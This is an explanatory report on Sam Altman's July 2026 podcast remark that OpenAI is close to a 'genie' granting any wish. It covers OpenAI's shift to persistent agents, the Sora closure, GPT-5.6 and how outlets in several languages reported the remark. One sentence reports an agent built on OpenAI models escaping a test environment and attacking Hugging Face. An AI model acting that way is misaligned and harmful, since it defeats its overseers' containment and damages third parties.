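# Sam Altman's July 2026 remark that OpenAI is close to making "a genie" that can grant any wish

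## What OpenAI was building and promising before July 2026

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 25 July 2026 the podcast Relentless published an interview in which he said that OpenAI was close to making a genie that could grant any wish. He had been making similar promises in plainer terms for more than a year, in an essay, on other podcasts and through the products OpenAI chose to build or drop.

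OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders included Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, who is now its president. Altman had taken over Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups, only a year before. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said he risked that coveted job because he believed that building AGI, and making it a net force for good, would be among the most exciting and useful things anyone could do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

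OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 as a chatbot. A person types a message, and a language model (a program that has learned from huge quantities of text) writes a reply. An agent uses the same kind of model to carry out a task in many steps with software tools. For example, it might search an inbox, open a spreadsheet, run some code, check the result and continue. A persistent agent keeps working for its user over days or weeks and remembers earlier work. Most of OpenAI's work in the year before the Relentless interview aimed to move from chatbots to persistent agents.

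### "The Gentle Singularity"

The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the word "singularity" with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and something close to a merger of humans and computers around 2045. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Kurzweil used the word to mean an unmistakable break, after which nobody can predict the course of technology.

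Altman uses the word for something slower. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay he posted in June 2025, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can turn back, but the future he described is fairly familiar. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. Each advance would astonish them briefly before they came to expect it, so someone amazed by a well-written paragraph would soon wonder when AI will be able to write a novel. He wrote that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems able to find novel insights would likely come in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the physical world might come in 2027.

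Altman expected several feedback loops to drive this progress. Researchers use AI to speed up AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", meaning an early form of AI that improves itself without people. Revenue from AI pays for more data centres, which run more AI. Eventually, robots would build other robots, along with factories and data centres. Altman's claim about price depends on that last loop. Once machines automate the production of data centres, he argued, the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity. He put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours, which an efficient lightbulb uses in a couple of minutes. At that rate, a thousand queries take about a third of a kilowatt-hour. He concluded that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was well within reach. That figure covers only the electricity used to run an existing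 chatbot. It excludes the chips and buildings, which stay expensive until robots can automate their production, and agents, which may work for hours on a single request.

Altman proposed that developers first solve the alignment problem, by which he meant being able to robustly guarantee that AI systems act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failure was the social media feed, whose algorithm is very good at keeping people scrolling in the moment, at the expense of what they would prefer on reflection. Developers would then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country", and give users a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society decides on.

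The word "collectively" matters for the later talk of genies, because a machine that does whatever its owner asks could still fail Altman's test if the request is bad for everyone else, or for the owner in ten years' time. The essay gives no method for solving alignment and no way to tell when it has been solved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts but accused him of trying to persuade readers that all would be well when, in Mowshowitz's view, it plainly would not be by default. Altman did concede that things would go wrong, and that a small misalignment does great harm when hundreds of millions of people rely on the system. His reassurance depends on society adapting quickly, as it has to past technologies, but none of those could do research on their own successors.

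Near the end of the essay, he described something similar to the genie. He wrote that the industry was building "a brain for the world" that would be personalised and easy for everyone to use, and that people would lack only good ideas.

### From a chatbot to a personal assistant

Altman had described the personal part of that promise a month earlier, at an investor event in May 2025. Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'* (2025) records him imagining a ChatGPT that remembers the whole context of a user's life. In a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building*, he similarly told the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that OpenAI wanted to be people's "personal AI subscription", that most people would have one, and that the enormous spending on infrastructure was there to support it.

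In October 2025, office software in which people's AI agents settle routine matters with each other and consult the humans only when necessary was still mostly something Altman wished for. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked how far OpenAI was from using such software internally. "Very far," Altman replied, though he suspected that was because nobody there had tried. By December, according to CMSWire's *I Spoke With Sam Altman*, he and the former Apple designer Jony Ive were planning a small family of devices that would follow what was going on around their owner. During a meeting, a device might whisper a reminder about a question the owner was about to forget.

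Altman gave the fullest version of this promise on 21 April 2026, in his first joint podcast interview with Brockman, Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). He said OpenAI was no longer far from "a model that just knows all of your context": the user's life and the people in it, their work and concerns, and whatever is on their computer and in their browser. That wording comes from a newsletter, The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter*. The podcast's own description of the episode is shorter and more concrete, and refers to a "personal AGI" that has learned its owner's calendar and taste and books concert tickets without asking.

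Letting an agent act without asking is the hard part, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more careful about it when the journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed him on stage that summer. In Kantrowitz (2026), *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he described a persistent entity that takes goals from its user and thinks all day about what it could usefully do. He said the ideal interface was almost no interface. His example was an OpenAI employee organising an event, whose agent asked the guests about their diets and drew up a seating chart. Such an agent, he said, might draft the emails and leave the person to send them, draft them and ask permission to send, or simply send them if the person had come to trust it. He said OpenAI could not grant that trust; the system had to earn it, and people would need controls and oversight in the meantime.

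### Why OpenAI closed Sora

An assistant that works all day needs a lot of compute, the chips and electricity that run AI models, and OpenAI did not have enough for everything it had started. The clearest effect of the shortage was the closure of Sora, its app for generating video, which OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026. Sora had reached the top of the iPhone's App Store soon after its September 2025 launch, but according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*, copyright holders soon objected to what people were making with it. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using significant compute when every leading AI company was short of it.

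The week before, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, had told staff that the company was pausing all "side quests" to concentrate on coding and other high-productivity uses, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). OpenAI also gave up on video inside ChatGPT and stopped trying to handle purchases for shoppers. The Sora app was to close on 26 April, and outside developers could use the underlying model until 24 September, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter's *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. The Sora team moved to robotics and to "world models", which simulate physical surroundings. OpenAI planned to combine ChatGPT, its web browser and its coding agent, Codex, in one desktop program. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman explained that the company had decided text models would be enough to reach AGI and had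 committed its resources to them.

Altman explained OpenAI's refocusing in July on the business podcast Invest Like the Best. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* ("Altman reviews OpenAI's hardest year"), a detailed account by Long Yue on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports him as saying that the past year had been rough and that this was partly his fault. Early in 2025 OpenAI had committed itself to buying computing power on a scale that many suppliers thought mad, and it worried that revenue might not keep up. Consumer apps and media were a hedge, meant to use the chips if demand grew slowly. Demand grew very fast, and these products were soon competing with the main business for the same chips. *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026) quotes Altman as saying, about 55 minutes into the Relentless recording itself, that Sora "would have been super successful" and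 reports that he cut it to free compute for coding.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea of intelligence too cheap to meter. OpenAI had to kill a popular product to find chips for another, which is rationing, and when chips are scarce it matters who gets them. Altman and Brockman had argued about that on Core Memory. According to The AI Corner, Altman could see a future in which everybody feels ten times richer while perhaps ten people, the ones who gather the most compute and use agents best, become trillionaires. He could also see one with less inequality and less total wealth. Brockman preferred a third, with access to compute for everyone. Altman ruled none of them out, a much less definite position than he had taken ten months earlier, when his essay called wide distribution "critically important".

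### What people could use in the week of the interview

When the Relentless interview appeared, OpenAI's newest models, the GPT-5.6 family, had been on general release for sixteen days. The family consisted of Sol, the most capable; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, the fast and cheap one. The US government had asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed, but its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* objected that this sort of government access process should not become the long-term default. General release followed on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported.

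OpenAI's prices give some idea of how far the cost of intelligence still was from the cost of electricity. The company charges software developers by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. According to Techzine, a million tokens of output cost $30 from Sol, $15 from Terra and $6 from Luna. Ordinary customers needed a paid plan to use Sol. Sol also had an "ultra" mode, which by default ran four agents in parallel on one task.

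On the same day, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, the nearest thing it then sold to the assistant Altman had been describing. OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis* (2026), present it as an agent for longer tasks that does research, works across a customer's connected apps and files, and produces finished documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Users can watch its progress, redirect it, approve important actions and schedule tasks to repeat. It was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, applied to a wider range of work. It went first to the more expensive plans and to education customers, and was due on the cheaper paid plans a few days later, though people on the free plan could use it through the desktop program, as Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT Work and GPT-5.6* noted. Companies had already had shared agents for their teams since April, when OpenAI introduced them in *Introducing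 workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026).

These systems were strongest at work with a clear measure of success. OpenAI described Sol as the state of the art in coding, knowledge work, cybersecurity and science. In April an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had solved one of the long-open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which fulfilled Altman's forecast of novel insights in 2026. The models had also clearly improved at using tools. Brockman told Kantrowitz that when OpenAI first let ChatGPT connect to other software, in 2023, the model could handle about three connections before it started forgetting things; now it could have hundreds. He said nearly as many people inside OpenAI used Codex as used Slack, the messaging service the whole company runs on. Nine months earlier Altman had called agents that settle office business among themselves "very far" off. Making a seating chart is easier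 than that, but it shows clear progress in that direction.

The models did worse on tasks whose answers can't be marked right or wrong. On Core Memory, the host Ashlee Vance complained that AI prose still had no soul. Brockman replied that writing is harder to judge than a proof, so training lacks a clear signal for improving it. Models also struggled with long, untidy jobs in the real world. Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast reviewed the evidence in an episode recorded on 3 July, Wiblin (2026), *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*. It included simulated vending-machine businesses, a "village" of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop whose AI managers had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin counted the nature of this weakness among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. He was speaking six days before the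 general release of GPT-5.6, so his assessment applies mainly to slightly older models. There were also concerns about safety. In the days before the Relentless interview came out, news broke that an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

### "Very close" to AGI

According to Long, Altman said on the podcast Invest Like the Best that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was already near the threshold. He expected the general public to take up robots within two or three years, as it had taken up ChatGPT.

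Altman had made a similar claim earlier in the year, when he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he took it back, saying that he had meant it as a spiritual statement, not a literal one, and that AGI would still need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. By July, in a clip from Wallstreetcn's *如果回到2019年，GPT-5.6就是AGI，只是标准一直在变*, he was arguing that people in 2019 would have called GPT-5.6 AGI and that the standard has kept moving since. He also argued that the term should never have referred to one particular model, and that what matters is the whole process of producing one model after another.

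This view has some merit, since a person from 2019 would surely be amazed by an agent that solves Erdős problems and organizes email. But if AGI is a process, nobody can ever show that Altman was wrong about when it would arrive. The charter's definition is harder to reinterpret because it refers to most economically valuable work, and much of that work is more like running a café than proving a theorem.

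## What Altman said on the Relentless podcast

Relentless is an interview podcast hosted by Ti Morse. Its guests are mostly founders, often of companies that make large physical things. The episode before Altman's was about nuclear reactors, and the one after was about drones. Altman's interview, Morse (2026), *Sam Altman*, runs just under 70 minutes, and its full title continues "How to Start a Startup".

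Much of the conversation fits that title. *Sam Altman Says We're Already Living Inside the Singularity*, an article in The VC Corner, a newsletter for founders and investors, lists ten lessons from the full conversation, only three of them mainly about the future of AI. The others include how to read a growth curve, how to live through a bad week, and why people who leave big companies ask for too little. Altman brought up the genie about 43 minutes in, while reflecting aloud to a friendly host, and he didn't mention a product or date for it.

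### The passage, sentence by sentence

The opening sentence of the passage was the one widely repeated. The News International's *Are we closer to a real-life 'genie' that grants any wish* (2026) quotes Altman in English as saying that "we are close to creating a 'genie' that can grant any wish". *Un genio que concede cualquier deseo* (2026), from RT en Español, the Spanish-language service of the Russian state broadcaster, links the sentence to 43 minutes and 23 seconds into the recording and reports the rest of the passage. Its quotations are translations into Spanish, so an English version can give their sense but not Altman's exact words.

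Altman's "we" could mean OpenAI or humanity. OpenAI is the natural reading because he runs the company, but *ChatGPT'nin patronu 'en büyük korkularımdan biri' diyerek açıkladı* (Kaya, 2026), a report in the Turkish business daily Dünya, has him saying that humanity is close, and The News International also writes of humanity. If he meant OpenAI, he was also making a claim about his own company's next few products, whereas a rival's system would make him right if he meant humanity.

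According to RT, Altman then spoke of an enormous responsibility and said the first wishes should benefit society broadly. In The VC Corner's version, the first requests need to benefit humanity broadly. *奥特曼惊人预言：AI将像"神灯精灵"一样实现人类愿望* (2026), from the Chinese games site 3DM, makes the claim stronger: the first wish should be something good for all of humanity. Hardly anything is good for everyone, and "broadly" allows for exceptions, such as a cheap new drug that is bad for the maker of the old one.

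He then said the first wishes should bring the world to a point where many more people can have many more wishes. This is the old trick of wishing for more wishes, and it makes sense as a plan. Someone with an early and very capable AI could ask it for a better video game, but asking for cheaper chips and power would let other people use AI too. The feedback loops in Altman's 2025 essay worked the same way.

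Altman added that the range of possible wishes is extremely wide and leaves a lot of room for creativity. According to RT, he also found it exciting to think about what the technology might do with human preferences and values always guiding it. RT paraphrases this remark, which is the closest its account comes to the idea that users will still decide which problems to solve. The News International similarly describes a system "capable of executing virtually any task requested by a user". Neither outlet reports Altman promising that the machine will never act unasked.

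Altman ended the remark by describing how strange it feels to start making wishes, have the computer grant them, and realise that you had not really expected it to work and do not know what to do next. RT presents this as a striking warning about what absolute power will do to the human mind, which seems stronger than the words it quotes. He sounds more like he is describing an experience that he and his colleagues have already had with a coding agent. The VC Corner's summary supports this milder reading, because it says that Altman pointed to mathematics as the clearest current example, where a model had solved a decades-old open problem in days.

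3DM's version joins the opening and the last part into a single quotation, in which Altman says a genie is close and that when you start making wishes the computer will grant them. It leaves out the puzzled "now what?", so the last part reads as a second promise rather than a remark about surprise.

Altman also described the genie as something OpenAI was close to making, not as the company's purpose. It was others, including Wallstreetcn's *AI将变成阿拉丁神灯，但别让少数人替你许愿* ("AI will become Aladdin's lamp, but don't let a few people make your wishes for you"), that called it OpenAI's "ultimate goal". OpenAI's stated aim was still AGI that benefits humanity. A genie may fairly describe what Altman hopes AGI will lead to, but nobody at OpenAI had adopted it as a target.

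### Five claims

The passage is short, but it contains five separate claims:

- a forecast, that the genie is close
- a scope, that it can grant any wish
- a division of labour, in which people choose and the machine does the work
- a duty, that the early wishes should be ones with broad benefits
- a distribution, in which many more people end up with many more wishes

Events can confirm or refute the forecast and the scope once someone defines them precisely. The division of labour is partly a prediction about how the products will behave and partly a hope. The duty is a moral claim, so evidence can only show whether OpenAI acts on it. The distribution can be measured, though Altman's wording makes that claim easy to satisfy.

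#### How close is "close"?

Altman gave no date for the genie, so his forecast has no deadline. On Invest Like the Best, he forecast that robots would take two or three years to catch on. A genie would need robots to grant physical wishes, such as cooking dinner or repairing a roof, so by his own forecasts that kind of genie was at least a couple of years away. But the last part of the passage, in which the computer grants the wishes, suggests that he may have been thinking only of wishes a computer can grant by itself.

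Long reports that on the same podcast, Altman conceded that he was perhaps too confident about OpenAI's progress and the models it was about to release. Earlier in the year, he had also retracted what he told Forbes about AGI. Both are useful context for his claim that OpenAI is "close" to making a genie.

The Relentless interview shows where Altman's confidence comes from. He told Morse about the first days of ChatGPT, when usage spiked, dipped and then spiked higher. OpenAI's researchers called each new peak a fluke. Altman did not believe them, because he had spent years advising start-ups at Y Combinator and thought he knew what compounding growth looked like. On the fifth day ChatGPT passed a million users, and he went home and told his partner that their quiet life was ending. The VC Corner reports that he thinks the progress of AI models compounds in much the same way, and that this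 is what he would most like founders to understand.

Extending curves has a good record as a forecasting method in AI, where people who did it have usually done better than people who expected the curves to flatten. It works less well for predicting a genie. Going from a million users to ten million is an increase in one quantity, but running a café is a different kind of task from proving theorems, so a steep curve for theorem proving is only weak evidence about when a model will be able to run a café. Someone would have to show that the curves for untidy work are also rising steeply and then say where on them "any wish" lies.

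Altman's account is also subject to a selection effect, which he partly acknowledged. He told Morse that by 2019 a company with Google's resources should have made OpenAI irrelevant, and that he had worried at the time that OpenAI's inner conviction might be self-deception. The conviction turned out to be right, but founders whose conviction was self-deception tend not to be invited onto podcasts about how to start a start-up.

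#### What "any wish" can mean

No machine could ever grant literally "any wish". Two candidates can each wish to win the same election, and someone can wish for the sincere love of a person who dislikes them. Altman obviously did not mean the phrase literally. The News International's version, "virtually any task requested by a user", is more sensible and closer to being testable. One could give the system a large sample of tasks that people actually want done and count how many it completes to their satisfaction.

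The result would depend heavily on who supplied the sample. In July 2026 a sample from programmers would have produced a much higher score than one from café managers. It would also depend on whether the sample contained only requests people already make of computers. People adjust their requests to what they think they can get, so a system can satisfy most of its users' requests long before it can satisfy most of their wishes.

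Even the sensible version goes beyond AGI. The charter's definition of AGI covers only *most* economically valuable work, while the genie could do virtually anything, including things no human can do now. So in the same month, Altman described both AGI and something well beyond it as close. From the passage alone, he could have meant that the second will follow the first very quickly, because AI will by then be doing the research that improves AI, or he could have been using both words loosely.

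#### Who chooses

The division of labour is the most reassuring part of the picture, but it is unclear because RT's phrase about human preferences and values could describe two different arrangements. In one, a person decides what to ask for each time. In the other, developers train a model on many people's judgements of good and bad answers, and the model then acts on what it has learned. Human preferences guide both arrangements, but the user chooses only in the first.

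The products OpenAI was building fall somewhere in between. In the interview, Altman called persistent agents the third phase of AI products. The first two are presumably the chatbot and the agent that does one job and stops. A chatbot waits for a question, so the user chooses what it works on. A persistent agent like the one Brockman described gets a goal and then finds things to do. If it rebooks a flight because its owner's meeting has moved, the owner chose the trip and the agent chose the new flight. The agent makes more of the choices as the goals become broader, and a person who asks for "a good year for my business" has decided very little.

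OpenAI could measure and publish how often its agents act without specific approval and how often people reverse the agents' actions. A low reversal rate would be encouraging, although it could also mean that people had stopped checking. A machine that follows instructions may still not do what the person meant, which is a separate and much older problem.

Altman's advice to founders raises a further doubt about how well people would use a genie. The VC Corner reports that he found the ambition of people arriving from large American companies to be catastrophically low. He said most of them had never gone long without a parent, teacher or boss shaping what they were allowed to want, and that most cultures punish people for wanting too much out loud. His remedy is to give them a task slightly beyond what they think they can do, let them succeed, and repeat, which is a slow process. If that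 is right about start-up founders, who tend to be ambitious, it must be even more true of everyone else, and most people given a genie would ask for something small. His essay had predicted that people would lack only good ideas. The interview suggests that this lack could be serious, and the "now what?" at the end of the genie passage may be an early sign of it.

#### Which wishes come first

Altman describes a duty over the first wishes but doesn't say who has it. Until the system is cheap, the company that owns it has to decide which uses of something so scarce and powerful benefit society broadly. This is hard to avoid, but it means that a few people choose for everybody else during the early period he describes.

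OpenAI's behaviour gives some idea of how it would choose. When it ran short of chips in the spring, it used them for coding. Altman told Morse that OpenAI had been badly behind in coding tools and that the standard advice was to leave a category once a competitor dominates it. OpenAI asked its staff to try anyway and presented the work as an important mission. He said many of the best engineers he knows now use the result, Codex, every day.

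There is a decent case that better coding is a wish with broad benefits. Software goes into almost everything, and AI that writes good software also speeds up AI research, so it is close to a wish for more wishes. It is also what businesses were most willing to pay for. Broad benefits and business demand both favored coding in 2026, so the choice shows little about what OpenAI would do if the two conflicted, for instance if the most useful early wish were a treatment for a disease of poor countries.

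#### More people, more wishes

The distribution claim can in principle be measured by how many people use the system, what they pay, and how much they can ask of it before they hit a limit. But "many more people" and "many more wishes" are comparisons with the present, so they would come true even if a billion people got a slightly better chatbot while a few thousand got a genie. Altman had described this kind of future on Core Memory, one with ten trillionaires.

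OpenAI has a commercial reason to spread its systems widely. According to Long, Altman said on Invest Like the Best that training a large model is very expensive, but that a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue from running models for customers would cover it. He said OpenAI wanted to sell the best, most abundant and most cost-effective intelligence and let others build on it, rather than swallow every start-up and every company. That business needs a great many customers, but they must be able to pay, so the commercial reason does not extend to the poorest people.

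Altman also made a historical argument to Morse. As a child, he used to debate with his parents which technology of the Industrial Revolution mattered most. His answer now is the joint-stock corporation, because it let strangers pool their money and share the risk of untried inventions. He connects this with the collapse of extreme poverty over the past century. By his account, then, an invention needs the right institution around it before most people gain from it, which seems right. That is a reason to want more detail than he gives in this passage about the institutions that would surround a genie.

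The corporation is also an awkward example for him because the British East India Company, a joint stock corporation, ended up with an army and ruled much of India. (A guest from the freight company Flexport had discussed the East India Company and the opium trade on Morse's podcast in May.) Pooled capital spread wealth, but it also produced a private firm with the powers of a state, which is close to what Altman said he feared most from AI.

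### "AI authoritarianism"

Altman's term for that fear is AI authoritarianism, in which a few people or companies use AI to control the world. Kaya reports that he named it as one of his greatest concerns. According to The VC Corner, he worries less about a rogue machine than about a few firms deciding they should run the technology on everyone else's behalf. His answer is abundance, with powerful, cheap AI available to as many people as possible. Haberler's *OpenAI CEO'su* (2026), a Turkish news report, puts this answer directly beside the genie remark. The two are connected because a machine that can grant any wish would be frightening if only a few people had one.

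According to Wallstreetcn's summary, Altman opposes letting a few people monopolise control of the future in the name of safety. The VC Corner attributes a broader claim to the interview, that every time people have traded liberty for safety, they have lost out in the long run. Altman had some experience with the issue. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, national leaders openly asked whether someone should halt the technology, and he visited 28 countries in 35 days to calm things down. He hated the trip, and by the end he was half asleep and seeing his childhood bedroom, which he took as a sign that he should stop.

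The worry that safety can be a pretext has some merit. A company that says its model is too dangerous for the public may be right, but it also keeps the model for itself. The historical principle is much too strong, though. People gave up the freedom to drive drunk and to keep dynamite in the cellar, and few regret it. Those freedoms were limited because they put other people at risk, as would a machine that could design a pathogen on request. The more capable the machine, the more harm its worst uses could do. Cheap access for all therefore makes it harder for one company to keep that power for itself but easier for people to misuse it, and Altman needed to explain how to balance these dangers. He returned to the subject in an August interview, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), where he said he wanted people "to deeply control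 the future".

Subscribing to a genie also wouldn't give people control over it. The company would still set the price, decide which wishes to refuse, and be able to withdraw the service, as Sora's users had just learned. If a billion people subscribed to OpenAI's agents, a handful of people at OpenAI would still decide what all those agents would and wouldn't do, which is a lot of power even if they use it well.

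Competition would limit that power. Altman told Invest Like the Best that he always assumes the world will have good, cheap models from other developers. Long reports that Altman would prefer people didn't use distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one, but that it was not among his ten biggest worries. Distillation may be the best evidence in his favour, because if rivals can copy most of a leading model's ability at low cost, no company will be the only one with a genie for long. But this depends on the leader's advantage staying small, and a leader whose AI is doing its own research might improve faster than others could copy it.

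### Chips, then electricity

Cheap access for all also needs hardware. Altman told Morse that chips were the bottleneck and that electricity would be the next one. About twelve minutes after the genie passage, he explained that he had cut Sora, a video app, because OpenAI had too few chips to keep it open.

These are compatible, but only if the supply of compute grows enormously. Altman's figure for an average ChatGPT query is 0.34 watt-hours. If an agent did the equivalent of one such query every ten seconds, all day, it would make 8,640 queries and use about 2.9 kilowatt-hours, perhaps a tenth of what an American household uses in a day. One agent for each of a billion people would together draw about 120 gigawatts around the clock, roughly a quarter of the average electricity consumption of the United States. These assumptions are crude. Chips will become more efficient, and many agents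 would sit idle for most of the night. But a step in an agent's work is often much longer than a chat reply, and a billion people is about an eighth of the world's population.

Altman had been betting on this growth for some time, though most suppliers thought he was mad. Long reports that he compared finding willing suppliers to raising money for a young start-up, where most people say no but you need only one or two to say yes. Microsoft was the first, and Oracle later became an important partner. Altman was right to expect growth, but he still bet too little on it. Until supply catches up, the shortage will keep prices high and limit access to those who can pay for the chips.

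### Work after the genie

Altman did not expect a machine that grants any wish to end most work. He told Morse that he did not foresee a four-hour working week, and The VC Corner reports that he expects most jobs to adapt better than people fear. According to Wallstreetcn's summary, he also rejected blind fear of a jobs apocalypse.

The view is consistent with his essay, in which people soon take each advance for granted. If wants grow as fast as the means of satisfying them, there will always be more work to do, but not necessarily for people. For people to keep their jobs, there must be tasks that customers still prefer a human to do or that a human does more cheaply, and there will be fewer of those as the genie improves. The forecast that AI will soon do virtually any task is therefore in tension with the forecast that most jobs will adapt. The two are easiest to reconcile if "any wish"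 means much less than it appears to.

Another part of the interview may explain his attitude better than the economics does. Altman argued that the opposite of a bad day is not a good day but no day at all. He credited the investor Naval Ravikant with the idea that if your life had a fast-forward button, it would be over, because you would skip the dull and painful parts until nothing remained. Altman offered this as comfort for founders in trouble, but it also applies to a genie. A machine that delivers the result of any effort without the effort is a kind of fast-forward button, and on this view sensible people would not use it for things they enjoy doing.

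Altman made an exception for mathematics, where, according to The VC Corner, he said the capability came faster than the field could absorb it. A mathematician who has spent ten years on a problem wants to know the answer but also wants to be the one who finds it. If a model settles the problem over a weekend, the mathematician gets the answer but loses the chance to find it first.

### "In the singularity"

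"We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment," Altman told Morse, as quoted by The VC Corner. Thirteen months earlier, he had described humanity as only past the event horizon. The singularity is at the centre of a black hole, so taken literally the new remark implies a large change in a year, but he probably didn't intend that comparison. He also said that there was no single tipping point, which is consistent with his essay.

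Altman said that an idea he and his colleagues used to joke about over lunch had become real. Kaya reports a more specific claim, that AI no longer only imitates people and can now develop in unpredictable ways. This is closer to the usual meaning of a singularity, but it is in tension with the genie comparison, because if nobody can predict how the technology will develop, it is difficult to be sure that human preferences will always guide it. Altman could correctly reply that people can trust a system's aims without foreseeing its discoveries, as they trust a good doctor without knowing the diagnosis. But people need a reason for that trust, and Altman mostly expressed a hope to Morse.

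The VC Corner cites as evidence for the singularity the shrinking gaps between new frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which fell from 444 days to weeks. Release dates are a poor measure of progress, since a company can ship small improvements often or large ones rarely. The newsletter is also careless with its other example, a start-up that outbuilds an established company in far less time. It gives the start-up's age as two weeks in one place and ten weeks in another, and the established company's age as sometimes one year and sometimes ten. The pace of mathematical results is better evidence, because solving a problem that was open for decades does not depend on a company's marketing schedule.

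## How the press and the critics read it, July to September 2026

Journalists found two stories in the Relentless interview: Altman's genie remark and his claim that humanity is now in the singularity. The outlets that led with the genie were mostly smaller, and several wrote in Spanish, Turkish or Chinese. Most of the large English-language outlets chose the singularity claim. Critics then responded to the headlines they had seen, so the genie remark reached readers in many countries and changed a good deal as it spread, but hardly any experts argued about it.

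### The outlets that led with the genie

RT en Español published its story on 26 July, the day after the podcast, and gave the fullest account of the passage. Its headline presented the remark as Altman's promise about the next generation of AI, but nothing RT quotes from him amounts to a promise or mentions a generation of models. AI companies release new models several times a year, so a reader could easily take "next generation" as a rough delivery date. RT also wrote that Altman's priority was to make sure the first wishes benefit society, though the words it quotes don't specify who is responsible for that.

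RT kept the plural "wishes", the hope that many more people will have many more wishes, and the puzzled "now what?" at the end, but left out Altman's fear of AI authoritarianism. This is a little odd, because the article includes a warning about what "absolute power" will do to the human mind but doesn't address who will hold that power. RT covered the singularity in a separate article, so readers of the genie story saw only the promise. The Bolivian site eju.tv then reposted RT en Español's story with the same headline.

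The Mexican site La Verdad Noticias left the genie out of its headline, *Sam Altman asegura que la IA está cerca de cumplir cualquier deseo* ("Sam Altman maintains that AI is close to fulfilling any wish") (Michell, 2026). Because a genie is a figure of speech, readers who see the word know not to take "any wish" literally. Without it, the sentence is a flat claim about software, and La Verdad filed the article under "practical artificial intelligence". The article's summary does add that experts are debating the technology's reach, benefits and risks.

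The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, quoted Altman's opening sentence in English, but its headline asked whether we are "closer" to a real-life genie, and anyone can agree that we are closer than we were. PULSE's *Sam Altman says we are in the singularity*, a page from an automated news tracker, gives the headline from Inshorts, an Indian app that summarises news in a few lines. In that headline, OpenAI is close to creating a genie and Altman reveals "what his first wish will be". Altman's "we" was ambiguous, and The News International's headline took it to mean people in general, while Inshorts took it to mean OpenAI.

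Inshorts also changed the wishes. In RT's account, Altman talks about what the first wishes ought to do for society and names no wish of his own. The Inshorts headline about his first wish makes the remark sound personal. 3DM also reduced the wishes to one, though it kept the public purpose. A single wish is simpler, more dramatic and closer to the fairy tale, but it omits the part of Altman's remark that resembles a plan, in which early wishes make later ones possible for more people.

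3DM credits its article to Tech4Gamers, an English-language gaming site, and attributes Altman's words to unnamed media reports. His words therefore passed through at least two other newsrooms between the recording and 3DM's translation, which may explain how two separate remarks were printed as a single quotation.

3DM was also the most sceptical of these outlets. It told readers that the genie is only a metaphor for highly intelligent AI, which will not really grant every wish, and that the idea sounds outlandish at first and even somewhat dystopian. It added that generative AI is, for now, mainly valuable as an assistant in daily life and work. This explanation sensibly corrects the exaggeration about what AI will be able to do, but it doesn't address Altman's claim about timing. Even if "genie" just means very intelligent AI, he was still saying that such AI is close.

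### How "close" became an "ultimate goal"

3DM addressed Altman's claim about timing in its last paragraph, but replaced it with a different one. It called the genie an ultimate vision that the AI industry is striving towards, and said only time will tell when it will arrive, or whether it can. A few lines earlier, the same article quoted Altman saying that the genie is close, so the two passages can't both be a fair account of what he meant.

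Wallstreetcn made a similar change and left out "close" entirely. In its short summary, Altman says OpenAI's ultimate goal is to turn AI into a lamp genie that gives everyone material abundance and unlimited creativity. This replaces a forecast that could prove wrong with a goal that OpenAI could hold for fifty years without anyone being able to say it had failed. The difference matters to readers of a financial site because the genie would affect what OpenAI is worth now only if it were due soon.

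Wallstreetcn's version is also unusual in making the genie conditional. People must first get over their blind fear of a jobs apocalypse, AI power must not become concentrated, and humanity as a whole must decide what direction the wishes take. In RT's version, the genie arrives first and the early wishes then spread access to more people. A genie owned by one company would therefore be a failure in Wallstreetcn's version but a stage on the way to shared control in RT's, and the company could keep calling it a stage indefinitely.

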